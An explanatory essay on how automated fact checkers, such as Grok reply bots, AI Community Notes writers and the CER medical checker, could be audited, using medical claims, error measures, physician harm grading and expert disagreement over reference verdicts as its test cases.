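# Auditing automated fact checkers in use, with medical claims as the test case

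## What is an automated fact checker, and what would an audit of one establish?

An automated fact checker is a computer system that takes a claim and returns a verdict on its truth (true, false, mixed or cannot be verified), usually with a justification (an explanation or supporting sources). *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 121 works, reports that researchers have mostly designed these systems to assist professional fact-checkers. The public now uses them directly. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites a count of 1,555,275 English-language fact-checking requests to two chatbots, Grok and Perplexity, between February and September 2025.

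In an audit, someone examines an automated fact checker against stated criteria and reports the result to a party that can act on it. That reporting requirement distinguishes an audit from a published test that nobody has to respond to.

### From a claim to a verdict

*The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026), which sets shared tasks for builders of fact-checking software, lists the five jobs that research has concentrated on: detecting a claim worth checking, finding earlier checks of it, retrieving evidence, reaching a verdict and writing a justification. A claim worth checking might be a podcast guest's statement that vitamin C cures flu.

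A checker first has to detect the claim, which is one sentence in perhaps two hours of talk. *Combating Biomedical Misinformation through Multi-modal Claim Detection and Evidence-based Verification* (Barone, Romano and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical checker called CER that transcribes the audio and uses a language model to pick out statements relevant to clinical or public health decisions. The model should pick out "Vitamin C cures flu" but not "I felt dreadful all winter".

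Next the software looks for an earlier check of the same claim. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, describes its tool for this in *How AI can help fact checkers* (2025). The tool turns each sentence into a vector, a long list of numbers, and treats two sentences as similar in meaning when their vectors point the same way. This method alone often confused different people or places, so the engineers added a component that recognises names and trained another model to predict whether two claims match. Health claims can be confused in the same way. "Vitamin C cures flu" and "vitamin C shortens a cold" are worded alike, but a verdict on one does not settle the other.

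If no earlier check exists, the system needs to find evidence. CER searches PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, ranks the top 20 results and passes at most three to the model. It searches only abstracts, so a caveat that appears only in the body of a paper never reaches the model.

The system then has to decide what the evidence establishes and justify that decision. CER produces the justification before the final verdict. A large language model writes it along with a provisional true-or-false judgement. The system discards that judgement, and a smaller classifier reads the claim, the evidence and the justification and outputs "true", "false" or "not enough information". A fluent but mistaken justification can therefore lead the classifier to the wrong verdict.

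### What professional fact-checkers do that machines mostly skip

Kekatos and colleagues compare the automated steps with the routine that ethnographers and interviewers have documented in newsrooms. It has nine stages, in which fact-checkers monitor public debate, select a claim, match it to any earlier check, construct a checkable version of it, gather evidence, adjudicate, justify the verdict, correct the published verdict if it proves wrong, and intervene in the claim's spread. Software covers much of this routine, but Kekatos and colleagues found that it largely lacks the "construct" and "correct" stages, and that no work in their collection formally specifies either.

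Construction matters a great deal for the flu claim. "Cures" could mean that the illness ends or that it lasts a day less. The claim also leaves open the dose, who takes it, and whether they take it before or after infection. A checker that doesn't resolve these ambiguities explicitly still implicitly adopts one reading, so two checkers could return opposite verdicts on vitamin C without either misreading a study. Some software resolves part of the ambiguity by replacing a word like "it" with the thing it refers to, but this leaves the population and the measure unspecified.

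Correction is the duty to revisit a published verdict when the evidence changes. Fact-checking organisations do this by hand, under a published policy, dozens of times a year. When medical evidence changes, an automated checker without a correction stage has no set way to withdraw its earlier verdict.

Machines routinely perform matching and justification, but Kekatos and colleagues could not find a criterion for doing either correctly. They found no rule for when two claims are the same, and no requirement that the evidence entail the explanation. The professional standard is stricter on this point. The International Fact-Checking Network asks signatories of its code to give sources in enough detail for readers to repeat the check. Full Fact also offers a right of reply, where appropriate, to whoever made the claim, which is not part of any of the five automated tasks.

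### The checkers now in use

The most visible kind of automated fact checker is the reply bot, a chatbot that answers publicly under a social media post when a user tags it. Grok does this on X, typically within seconds. Wack and Warren sampled 47,899 such requests from January and February 2026 and used Claude, a language model, to classify the answers. They found that 30.4% of the answers named a source or gave a link, 59.8% referred to unnamed reports or searches, and 9.8% gave a verdict with no evidence.

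X also shows Community Notes, short notes with sources that appear under a post once raters who usually disagree find them helpful. Since September 2025, software has been able to propose them. Miller, Baxter and colleagues built the largest of these AI writers, the Community Writer, at SpaceXAI and describe it in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026). It produced 52% of the notes shown broadly on X between 2 and 29 June 2026. Two Grok models draft the notes, filters remove weak drafts, and another model deletes notes that are gathering poor ratings. Human raters decide which notes appear. The software is therefore designed to produce notes that raters will call helpful. Helpfulness is close to accuracy but not the same, so an auditor interested in truth would have to check the notes themselves. X displays notes that call a post misleading but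 never notes that confirm one, so an AI writer cannot publicly confirm sound medical advice that readers doubt.

It has not always been clear who runs these accounts. Indicator, a publication on digital deception, found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, and called them anonymous. Purnell (2026), in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, noted that X had not documented who operated the AI accounts or which models they ran. SpaceXAI has since published the Community Writer's code and a list of its accounts, so it is now clear who runs the biggest ones.

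Fact-checking organisations use claim-matching tools internally. More than 40 organisations in 30 countries use Full Fact's software, which processes about a third of a million sentences on a typical weekday. The software is a borderline case of an automated fact checker, because it finds repeats of claims that people have already judged and does not judge claims itself. In 2025 Full Fact wrote that it never uses a model to decide whether a claim is true, because no model could do so reliably.

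General chatbots such as ChatGPT, and search summaries such as Google's AI Mode, become fact checkers when people use them to check claims, as many do. *Althea* (2026), which presents a purpose-built checking assistant, compares it with both. Their makers did not release them as fact checkers, so it is harder to say what standard they should meet. Full Fact (2026) found that several chatbots repeated misinformation already in circulation, in some cases after the charity had published a correction.

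Finally, some tools check medical content that other AI systems have produced. One example is CER, a research system with a public demonstration. Its developers gave it 20 deepfake health videos and 20 authentic ones, and had it label a video fake if it contained at least one false claim. It sorted all 40 correctly, a result that Barone and colleagues call preliminary. The rule tests the medical content rather than the origin of the video, so it would mislabel an authentic video in which a doctor makes a false claim, or a deepfake whose claims are all true.

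### Why a benchmark score is not accountability

Much later work on accountability relies on the definition that the public administration scholar Mark Bovens gave in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *LAAF* (2026) applies this definition to applications built on language models and makes two further elements explicit: the standards for the judgement and the process for calling the actor to explain. For a fact checker, the actor is the company that runs it, and the forum might be a regulator, a court, a professional body or a newsroom that licenses the tool.

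Bovens argues that openness alone does not count as accountability, because publishing information does not oblige anyone in particular to scrutinise it. He does allow the consequences to come from someone other than the scrutineer. An ombudsman, for example, can often only expose a failure and leave enforcement to a parliament. An auditor of fact checkers could likewise work without the power to punish, provided that somebody who has that power receives the findings.

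Publishing a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of claims with known answers, explains nothing to the people entitled to object. The score can also be misleading. CER's best F1 score (a common summary of accuracy, on which 100 is perfect) was 95.20 on BioASQ, a set of 745 biomedical claims, but 61.14 on SciFact, a set of about 1,400 scientific claims. A high score on BioASQ is easy to get because about 82% of its claims are true. A program that answers "true" every time scores 90.34, even though it accepts every false medical claim in the set.

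A score also doesn't help anyone explain a failure. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) traced individual claims through a checker to see where the verdict went wrong. One claim stated that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The system retrieved the sentence that refutes this, and the model correctly concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted, but it entered "supported" in the verdict field. A safety rule then found no passage supporting that verdict and changed it to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

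This happened repeatedly. When the researchers made evidence easy to find, the system wrongly reported a lack of evidence on 34 claims, although the model had the complete evidence for 33 of them. A better search engine would have fixed almost none of those errors. When the researchers switched to full-sized collections, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points, and the model received the complete evidence less often on the Wikipedia claims. Whether a company should improve its checker's search or its use of evidence depends on which is failing, and the accuracy figure doesn't show that.

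### Who audits, with what access, and when

Older industries have settled what an audit requires. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) take three conditions from aerospace. The auditors must be independent outsiders, follow a traceable process against a standard, and test at the level where the fault would occur. A fault in the whole system therefore calls for a test of the whole system. Much of what is called AI auditing has no independent auditor, and the testing is often at the wrong level. Davis and colleagues cite a finding that over 57% of measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3% the full system. The difference between model and system is large for a reply bot, because users encounter the model together with its search tool, its hidden instructions and the thread it is replying to.

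In an internal audit, the company's own staff examine the product. They can see everything and fix what they find, but *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) reports that outsiders do not regard such audits as credible or independent. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, compare the practice to companies checking their own homework. In a commissioned audit, an outside firm or laboratory examines the product under contract. This usually gives the auditor better access, but the public rarely sees the terms, and the developer can substantially influence the timing, the scope and what gets published. In an independent audit, a university, charity or regulator chooses the claims and the criteria itself, but often has access only to what the product shows any user.

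That minimal position is called black-box access, meaning that the auditor can only send inputs to a system and read its outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) contrasts it with white-box access to the model's inner workings and with "outside-the-box" access to documents, data and internal test results. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for black-box access as the minimum, since it yields concrete evidence about the specific system and lets the auditor try situations that have not yet arisen. Black-box access should be enough to estimate how often a fact checker's verdicts are wrong, but it would not reliably have located the Labor Day error, which only the intermediate records exposed.

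The timing of an audit matters as much as the auditor's access. A test before release examines one fixed version on claims selected in advance. Once the checker is in use, the model, its sources and the claims all change, and the checker's behaviour changes with them, which auditors call drift. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Miller and colleagues paused updates to the Community Writer's code and models for four weeks so that they could describe a stable system, but outside auditors cannot pause updates. Even a system that is not being updated may give inconsistent results. Pavlíček and colleagues sometimes got different verdicts from identical requests.

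Testing a fact checker in use has its own difficulties. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) reports the first field test of AI-written notes on X. It compares 1,614 notes from the study's own AI writer, which ran for three months, with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X's design led the AI and human writers to submit at different times, so simply comparing which notes X displayed would have confused the effect of quality with the effect of timing.

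### Counting the errors

A checker can accept a false claim as true (a missed falsehood) or reject a true claim as false (a false alarm). Nan (2026), in *Generative AI and health misinformation*, stresses that both errors do damage in health, because missed falsehoods let harmful advice spread and false alarms suppress legitimate information. To count these errors, an auditor needs a reference standard, a set of expert judgements to score the checker's verdicts against. The table uses invented figures for 200 claims.

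| | Experts judge the claim false | Experts judge the claim true |
|---|---|---|
| Checker rejects the claim | 80 | 10 false alarms |
| Checker accepts the claim | 20 missed falsehoods | 90 |
| Share the checker gets right | Sensitivity: 80 of 100, or 80% | Specificity: 90 of 100, or 90% |

Sensitivity is the share of false claims that the checker rejects, and specificity is the share of true claims that it accepts. The program that always answers "true" on BioASQ has an accuracy of about 82%, but reporting the two measures separately shows that its specificity is 100% and its sensitivity is zero. These definitions count flagging misinformation as the positive result, as do Nan and the table. A study that counts "true" as positive would swap the two names.

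Kappa measures how much two judges agree beyond what chance would give. If *p* is the share of cases on which they agree and *c* is the share on which they would agree by chance, kappa is (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the table, the checker and the experts agree on 170 of 200 claims, or 85%. Given how often each says "false", they would agree on 50% by chance, so kappa is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. Two people who sorted 100 of Grok's replies for Wack and Warren into true, false, mixed and declined agreed with each other on 84%, a kappa of 0.76. Each agreed with Claude on 74%, a kappa of about 0.60.

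Nearly all of those disagreements were about whether a reply was mixed or took a side, and the two-by-two table has no cell for mixed verdicts. Grok gave a mixed verdict on 20.0% of the 24,439 posts for which Wack and Warren recovered an answer, and no verdict on 2.1%. If an auditor leaves mixed verdicts out, a checker can improve its score by hedging on every hard claim. Counting them all as errors is no better, because it penalises the checker for admitting doubt where the medical evidence is unsettled.

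## Why does a wrong verdict cost more when the claim is medical?

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who, after consulting ChatGPT, bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of table salt for three months. He had no psychiatric history, but he came to an emergency department saying that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and doctors held him involuntarily. The cause was bromide, an ingredient of many early twentieth-century sedatives that can produce psychiatric symptoms. His level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. As he improved, he explained that he had read about the ill effects of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and had decided to remove chloride from his diet. He spent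 three weeks in hospital and was stable two weeks after he left.

Laboratory tests established the poisoning, but only the patient's account linked it to ChatGPT. He told the doctors he had read there that bromide can replace chloride. They never saw the conversation and could only infer from the dates that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0. They suspected that the answer was about some other use, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what can replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. Their test showed that ChatGPT could produce such an answer, but not that the man had received one. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* reports that in 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was training its products to prompt users to seek professional advice.

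The man was asking for a substitute, not checking a claim, but a fact checker could fail in the same way. "Bromide can replace chloride" is true for some chemical uses but dangerously false for food, so a checker that answered "true" could be right about the chemistry and still put someone in hospital. Nan notes that a lot of health misinformation is partly true or taken out of context, which makes it hard for software to detect.

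A wrong verdict on a drug can make a reader ill, while one on a senator's voting record usually does no more than misinform. For the medical verdict to cause harm, someone has to read it, believe it and then take, drop or delay a treatment. A reader can do all this alone and on the same day, so a later correction may come too late. Evidence on how often this happens comes from separate studies of each step.

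### From a verdict to a belief

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI fact checks change what people believe. They showed a representative sample of 2,159 Americans the same 40 real political headlines, half of them true. Some participants judged whether each headline was accurate, and the rest said whether they would share it. The researchers also randomly assigned people to see the headlines alone, with a human-written fact check, with one written by ChatGPT, or with a button that revealed ChatGPT's check.

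ChatGPT labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines false and gave uncertain answers on the other two. It did much worse on the true headlines, labeling three true and four false and giving uncertain answers on 13. All of its outright errors were therefore false alarms.

The main outcome was discernment, the share of true headlines that a person believes minus the share of false ones. Human fact checks raised it by 18 percentage points. ChatGPT caught 90% of the false headlines, but its checks did not improve readers' discernment. They lowered it by 4.5 points, a change small enough to be due to chance.

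The effects on some headlines were larger than the average. When ChatGPT wrongly called a true headline false, belief in that headline fell by about 13 points. When it was unsure about a false headline, belief rose by 9 points, although this result comes from only two headlines. People were 11 points more willing to share true headlines that ChatGPT had confirmed, but it confirmed only three.

This experiment used ChatGPT 3.5, which is now very old. The model often replied that it had no information about the event in the headline, which should happen less often with web search. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how often current checkers err. It is better evidence of how readers react to errors, although they may react differently to medical claims than to political headlines.

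Later experiments have found that AI can move beliefs in either direction. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, cite one in which conversations with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and another in which language models persuaded people to believe such theories. They also cite preliminary findings that AI can influence attitudes to HPV vaccination. They take early work on reply bots, including a survey experiment on Grok and Perplexity, to suggest that such systems can bring corrections of dangerous misinformation to readers' attention. Whether AI helps or harms people in these ways therefore depends largely on whether it is right.

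### From a belief to a treatment

The best evidence that false health claims change what people do comes from Covid-19 vaccination. In a 2026 essay, DeVerna and colleagues cite an experiment in Britain and the United States in which Loomba and colleagues found that anti-vaccine messages can make people more hesitant. They also cite studies of real populations, in which Pierri and colleagues linked online misinformation to vaccine hesitancy and refusal, and Bollenbacher, Menczer and Bryden studied the effects of anti-vaccine tweets on vaccinations, cases and deaths. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that such content measurably reduced vaccination and added to the burden of disease.

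The experiment can establish cause, but it measured only what people intended to do. The population studies measured what people did, but places where people already distrust vaccines may also attract more misinformation about them. Because the two kinds of study agree, it is reasonable to think that false claims change behaviour. However, they examined posts rather than verdicts, so they do not show how much a checker's endorsement would add to that effect.

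Many people could act on a wrong answer. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) surveyed 3,488 American adults in June 2026 for *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* and found that 34% use chatbots for at least one health purpose. A quarter use them to work out what is causing symptoms, 22% to get information about treatments, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. A May 2026 poll by KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that 29% use AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. According to NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps*, the biggest increases are among first-time users and adults aged 45 and older. These figures cover health questions in general, so they include many people who have never asked a chatbot whether a particular claim is true.

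A doctor may catch a wrong answer before it does damage. In an earlier poll, from February and March 2026, KFF (2026) found that 58% of those who had used AI for physical health in the past year followed up with a doctor or other provider. Since 29% of adults had done so, roughly 12% of all adults used AI for physical health without following up. Among those under 30, the share was 21%. Many of their questions would not have needed a doctor, but when one of these people gets a dangerous answer, no professional is there to contradict it. Some have little choice. Of those who used AI for health, 19% said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason for using it.

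### Why both kinds of error can injure

If a checker accepts the claim that apricot kernels cure cancer, a patient may eat them and be poisoned by the cyanide they release, and may also abandon a treatment that works. Rejecting a true claim can be just as dangerous. Suddenly stopping a blood thinner can lead to a stroke, and a patient may stop taking the drug if a checker calls this warning a myth.

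A medical checker that rejects anything doubtful can lead readers to disbelieve true claims. A company might still prefer one, because endorsing quackery is the more embarrassing error. In the 2024 experiment, ChatGPT never endorsed a false headline, but when it wrongly marked true headlines as false, people believed them less. A true medical claim may be a warning, and a reader who dismisses it loses the protection it offers.

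Whether an error is a missed falsehood or a false alarm doesn't determine whether people will do something harmful or neglect something useful. Believing the apricot kernel claim can lead to both. An auditor therefore has to work out what a reader would do after believing the verdict, and how badly that could turn out.

### How physicians grade potential harm

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, developed a way to grade medical advice by the harm it could cause. They adapted 100 cases from real consultations in which a primary care doctor wrote to a specialist for advice. For each case they listed actions a doctor might plausibly take, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, 4,249 in all. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, independently rated every action from 1 to 9.

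The scale combines an established method for rating whether a treatment is appropriate with the World Health Organization's definitions of severity. A rating of 7, 8 or 9 means the patient should receive the action, and that leaving it out could cause mild, moderate or severe harm respectively. A rating of 3, 2 or 1 means the patient should not receive it, and that carrying it out could cause mild, moderate or severe harm respectively. Ratings from 4 to 6 mark actions of uncertain value and carry no grade of harm. For a simple urinary infection, for example, a standard antibiotic would rate high and an opioid for the pain would rate low.

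An action counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe; otherwise it dropped a level. For actions that were clearly appropriate or inappropriate, the three ratings fell within a three-point span 95.5% of the time. This suggests that physicians can grade potential harm with some consistency, at least when the right course is fairly clear.

Wu and colleagues then graded the advice of 20 language models and four clinical AI tools. The advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Over 80% of the severe errors were omissions, though the scoring software often counted an action as missing if the advice only implied it. These percentages describe potential harm to patients whose doctors followed the advice as if it were complete. They are not error rates for a checker that judges one public claim at a time, but an auditor could use the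 same grading method.

That auditor would still need physicians. The scoring software agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.80 against 0.78), but it only had to match advice to a list of actions that physicians had already graded. Language models that have to produce the scores themselves may be much less consistent. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which proposes using panels of models to score harm, cites a study in which different models' scores barely agreed, with a score of 0.042 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa.

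### A severity scale for claims

An auditor of fact checkers could grade each claim by what might happen if a reader acted on a wrong verdict. Three levels would probably be enough. The examples below are illustrative, and nobody has yet tested whether physicians would agree on them.

| Severity | What could follow from acting on the wrong verdict | False claim that the checker accepts | True claim that the checker rejects |
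|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Discomfort or wasted money, with no need for treatment | "Vitamin C cures flu" | "Taking vitamin C regularly shortens colds slightly" |
| Moderate | Illness or injury that needs treatment but should heal fully | "Cranberry juice cures a urinary infection" | "A urinary infection can spread to the kidneys" |
| Severe | Death, lasting damage or emergency hospital care | "Sodium bromide is a safe substitute for table salt" | "Suddenly stopping a blood thinner can lead to a stroke" |

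The grade depends on who the reader is. Believing that vitamin C cures flu would probably do little harm to a healthy 25-year-old, but it could be dangerous for a frail 80-year-old who puts off seeing a doctor. The auditor would have to tell the physicians which reader to imagine. The physicians should also grade the claims before they see the checker's verdicts, so that a striking error doesn't influence the grade.

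The auditor also has to decide what to do when the physicians disagree. Wu and colleagues required unanimity for a severe grade because they did not want a few alarmed raters to determine the results. An auditor more worried about missing a danger could treat a claim as severe if even one physician did. Both rules are defensible, but they could produce quite different counts from the same ratings, so the auditor should choose one before testing begins.

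Grading errors by severity changes how an auditor would compare two systems. Suppose that two checkers each accept 20 out of 100 false claims, so both have a sensitivity of 80%. If all 20 of one checker's errors are mild, while five of the other's are severe, the second is more dangerous. Wu and colleagues combine the levels into one score by giving severe errors more weight. This makes ranking easier, but any set of weights depends on a judgement about how many mild errors are as bad as one severe error. Publishing the count at each level lets readers make that judgement themselves.

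### What people would otherwise have read

Checkers also prevent harm, so an audit that counted only the injuries they cause would make any checker look bad. Someone who learns from a reply bot that apricot kernels are poisonous is better off for having asked. Wu and colleagues make this point by comparing models with a hypothetical adviser who recommended nothing at all. They found potential for severe harm in 37% of that adviser's cases, which was worse than every model they tested. They also ran a randomised study in which 101 physicians wrote better treatment plans when they had access to AI.

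Advice from these models was therefore safer than no action. But few people who consult a checker face that choice. West Health (2026) reports that more than half of Americans who use AI for health use it to supplement their care, before or after seeing a doctor. For them, a wrong verdict may conflict with good professional advice.

For others, the alternative to an automated checker is much worse. KFF's May poll found that 31% of adults use social media for health information at least monthly. Among everyone who uses it for health information, only 36% said they check what they find with a doctor or other provider most or all of the time, and 21% said they check it with a health agency's website. Even a checker that makes a fair number of mistakes could improve on an unchecked feed. Human fact-checkers did far better than ChatGPT in the 2024 experiment, but they cannot cover nearly as many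 claims.

A fair audit therefore compares what readers believe and do after using the checker with what the same readers would have believed and done without it. This requires a control group that sees the post alone, as in the 2024 experiment. ChatGPT 3.5 brought no overall improvement in that experiment, but a current checker might bring one on medical claims.

Even then, a good average would not excuse every error. The company that runs a checker can keep it, withdraw it, or repair it. In their 2026 essay, DeVerna and colleagues recommend that platforms treat health questions as a separate, higher-stakes category and answer them only from sources that professional medical societies have vetted. If a measure like that would have prevented a severe error at reasonable cost, the company should have to explain why it did not adopt the measure, even if most readers are better off with the checker.

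## How can an auditor decide what the right verdict on a medical claim is?

An auditor must decide what the right verdicts were before counting a checker's errors. This is easy for "sodium bromide is a safe substitute for table salt", which any toxicologist would call false. Many medical claims that people post online are harder to judge, and clinicians who read the same studies can reach different verdicts on them.

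### Five clinicians and ten abstracts

In *Decide less, communicate more*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked clinical experts to check real claims from Reddit, taken from a collection of 22,000 posts about 24 health conditions. The experts saw the whole post and, in the final round, a summary of the claim's population, intervention and outcome (who is affected, what they take or do, and what they expect to happen). For each claim, software searched about 800,000 abstracts of randomised controlled trials, in which researchers assign treatments by chance, and retrieved ten that seemed relevant.

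Each expert rated how well every abstract matched the claim's population, intervention and outcome, and whether it was relevant overall. The expert then gave a verdict based only on the abstracts, using one of six labels that ranged from "refutes" to "supports" and included "inconclusive" and "no relevant abstracts". In the later rounds, experts could add a second verdict based on their own clinical knowledge. They also wrote a paragraph explaining their reasoning. The task took about 20 minutes per claim.

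In each of the study's three rounds, the researchers met the experts to discuss disagreements and refine the instructions. Before the last round, they improved the search and added a filter to remove claims that no trial could test. Five experts then each judged the same five claims, giving 25 evidence-based verdicts. In 20 of the 25, the expert found no relevant abstract, and for three of the claims all five experts found none.

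The table shows kappa for each round.

| What the experts judged | Round 1 (10 claims) | Round 2 (5 claims) | Round 3 (5 claims) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the trial's intervention matched the claim's | 0.355 | 0.131 | 0.714 |
| Whether the trial's outcome matched the claim's | 0.279 | 0.173 | 0.200 |
| Whether the trial was relevant overall | 0.347 | 0.161 | 0.155 |
| Verdict from the evidence | 0.191 | −0.011 | 0.124 |
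| Verdict from expert opinion | not asked | −0.120 | −0.184 |

Joseph and colleagues considered an agreement score of about 0.5 reasonable for a task with this many labels. By the last round, the experts mostly agreed on whether a trial had tested the right treatment. Their agreement on the evidence-based verdict was barely better than chance, and their expert opinions matched less often than expected by chance.

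The kappa of 0.124 makes the disagreement look worse than it was. The published figures imply that a pair of experts gave the same verdict 70% of the time, mostly that the abstracts were no help. But when one label receives 20 of 25 votes, two experts will often choose it by chance, and chance alone would have produced about 66% agreement. Kappa is therefore roughly (0.70 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66), or 0.12.

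### Why they disagreed

One of the five claims came from a forum for people with cystic fibrosis. The poster had read that pineapple juice is good for sinus problems because it reduces inflammation, and asked whether anyone had tried it. The experts wanted to know how quickly the poster expected it to work. They also objected that less inflammation should not be the only measure of success, and they doubted that anyone had run a trial of pineapple juice in people with the disease.

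Experts could have disagreed about the verdict even if they had known what time frame the poster meant. If the poster meant relief within a few days, Joseph and colleagues consider the claim technically false. Two experts who agree about what the juice does might still label the claim differently. One might call it a minor inaccuracy because the juice may help slowly, while the other might call it a serious falsehood because someone could rely on the juice as a quick fix. Asking about severity separately, as the previous section suggested, should remove some of this disagreement.

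Another claim rested on a doubtful premise. A woman taking ADHD medication found that it seemed to stop working in the last ten days of her menstrual cycle. Her doctor suggested contraceptive pills, but she was interested in herbs "proven" to regulate the cycle. The experts couldn't tell whether "regulate" meant easing symptoms or skipping periods. They also thought she was wrong that her cycle affected the drug, and disagreed about whether this should count against the claim about herbs. If a checker answered "true", it would reinforce a belief the experts thought mistaken and do nothing about her actual problem.

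Experts also drew different conclusions from the same trials. In the second round, they assessed the claim that prednisone, a steroid, reduces kidney inflammation in lupus. One expert said the abstracts supported the claim, two said they partially supported it, and another said they partially refuted it. A fifth said none of the abstracts was relevant, because every patient in every trial had received prednisone, so the trials could not show what happens without it. Some experts had judged prednisone alone, while others had judged it in combination with another drug. The researchers added the summaries of population, intervention and outcome partly to prevent this.

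Often no suitable trial existed. Some claims had no intervention to test. For others, a trial would have been unethical, such as one that assigned people to smoke, or impractical because the claim was so specific. Researchers may also have thought some answers weren't useful enough to justify a trial.

### Dialogue in place of a verdict

Joseph and colleagues conclude that a medical fact checker should hold a conversation, as a doctor does, rather than return a single verdict. It would ask the person who posted about pineapple juice what kind of relief they hoped for and how soon. If it found no evidence, it would say so and suggest a related claim that researchers had tested. If there was no such claim, it would decline to give a verdict. Where experts disagreed, it would present their views. The study offers some support for this last idea, because the experts often accepted each other's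 written explanations even when they had chosen different labels.

The researchers did not build or test such a system. An auditor would still need a reference standard to judge whether it asked sensible questions and whether its final answer was right. Conversation also suits a private chatbot better than a reply bot, whose answers reach many readers who took no part in the exchange. When the system cannot ask questions, Joseph and colleagues suggest that it identify the plausible readings of a claim and check each one. An auditor can do the same.

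### How much five claims can establish

The final five claims came from only two forums, one for ADHD and one for cystic fibrosis. Three were about suspected drug side effects, including dandruff. The experts had only trial abstracts to read, which have little room for minor side effects, and this may be partly why they found nothing relevant. Joseph and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic search could have missed better trials, and recommend adding other kinds of evidence, such as cohort studies (which follow groups of people over time) and case reports. Specialists in cystic fibrosis with access to full papers and drug safety reports might have agreed more often.

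The result is more convincing because agreement was also low on 15 other claims in the earlier rounds, but 20 claims are too few to show how often medical claims lack a clear answer. Joseph and colleagues describe the version they published in July 2026 as a position paper, which seems right. Their study gives good reason to think that an auditor can't produce a reference standard just by giving clinicians a raw post and trial abstracts.

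### Why pharmacists and GPT-4o agreed on every claim

Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn (2026) got a very different result in *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt*. They tested two language models on 20 clinical statements, mostly about what drugs treat, who should not take them and what side effects they have. Three pharmacists, one of them Ryan, judged ten of the statements true and ten false. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, agreed with the pharmacists on all 20. OpenBioLLM-70B, an open model built for biomedicine, agreed with them on 19. Its one error was calling a true statement about chlorphenamine false. Chlorphenamine is an antihistamine that can relieve allergy symptoms in babies as young as one month.

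The choice of claims explains much of the difference. One of the true statements was "Mercaptopurine is indicated for maintenance of remission of Crohn's Disease", and one of the false ones was "Sumatriptan is used to treat dizziness and drowsiness". Each names a drug and a use, so its meaning is clear and a pharmacist can look up the answer in a standard prescribing guide. The models had to answer "true" or "false", and no claim had "cannot be verified" as its right answer. The Reddit claims, by contrast, were vague, personal and often untested.

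The time the experts needed is consistent with this. In another part of the study, the pharmacists took an average of 18 minutes to search for sources and check 16 claims from one chatbot answer. The clinicians who judged the Reddit posts needed about 20 minutes for one claim, even though software had already done the searching.

An auditor could therefore make the same checker look very good or very poor by choosing different claims. Ryan and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-3.5 answered 80% of questions about hypertension guidelines correctly, but only 36% where the evidence was weaker. The perfect score on 20 claims is also less impressive than it sounds, because a checker that is right 86% of the time would get them all right about once in 20 attempts.

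True-or-false verdicts on individual claims can also miss contradictions between them, as the chatbot answer that the pharmacists checked shows. In it, GPT-4o advised an imaginary 23-year-old woman who thought she might be pregnant and was taking isotretinoin, an acne drug that can seriously harm a fetus. The pharmacists rated 13 of the answer's claims true and three mostly true. But the answer advised her in one place to stop the drug after a positive pregnancy test, and in another to stop immediately. The pharmacists considered only stopping immediately safe. When GPT-4o checked its own answer, it found 13 claims, called them all true and missed the contradiction.

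No claim in the answer was rated false, but a woman who followed the wrong sentence could have harmed her pregnancy. The pharmacists caught the problem because their procedure checked separately for contradictions, clinical risks and missing information. An auditor who examines a checker's justifications as well as its verdicts needs to make the same checks.

### Where health datasets get their claims

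Developers usually test medical checkers on ready-made datasets, and how their claims were chosen also affects the scores. In *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims*, Kotonya and Toni (2020) collected 11,832 claims for the PUBHEALTH dataset from fact-checking sites, news agencies and a site that reviews health journalism. They reduced 141 labels to four (true, false, mixture and unproven) and dropped claims that fit none of these.

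Kotonya and Toni assumed that headlines from Associated Press and Reuters were true. These headlines make up 4,103 of the 6,176 true claims in their dataset and none of the false ones. One is "Families tell U.S. lawmakers of heparin deaths". An auditor can conclude from the label "true" that families testified, but not that heparin, a blood thinner, killed anyone. A program could also score well by learning to recognise the style of news agency headlines, without any medical knowledge.

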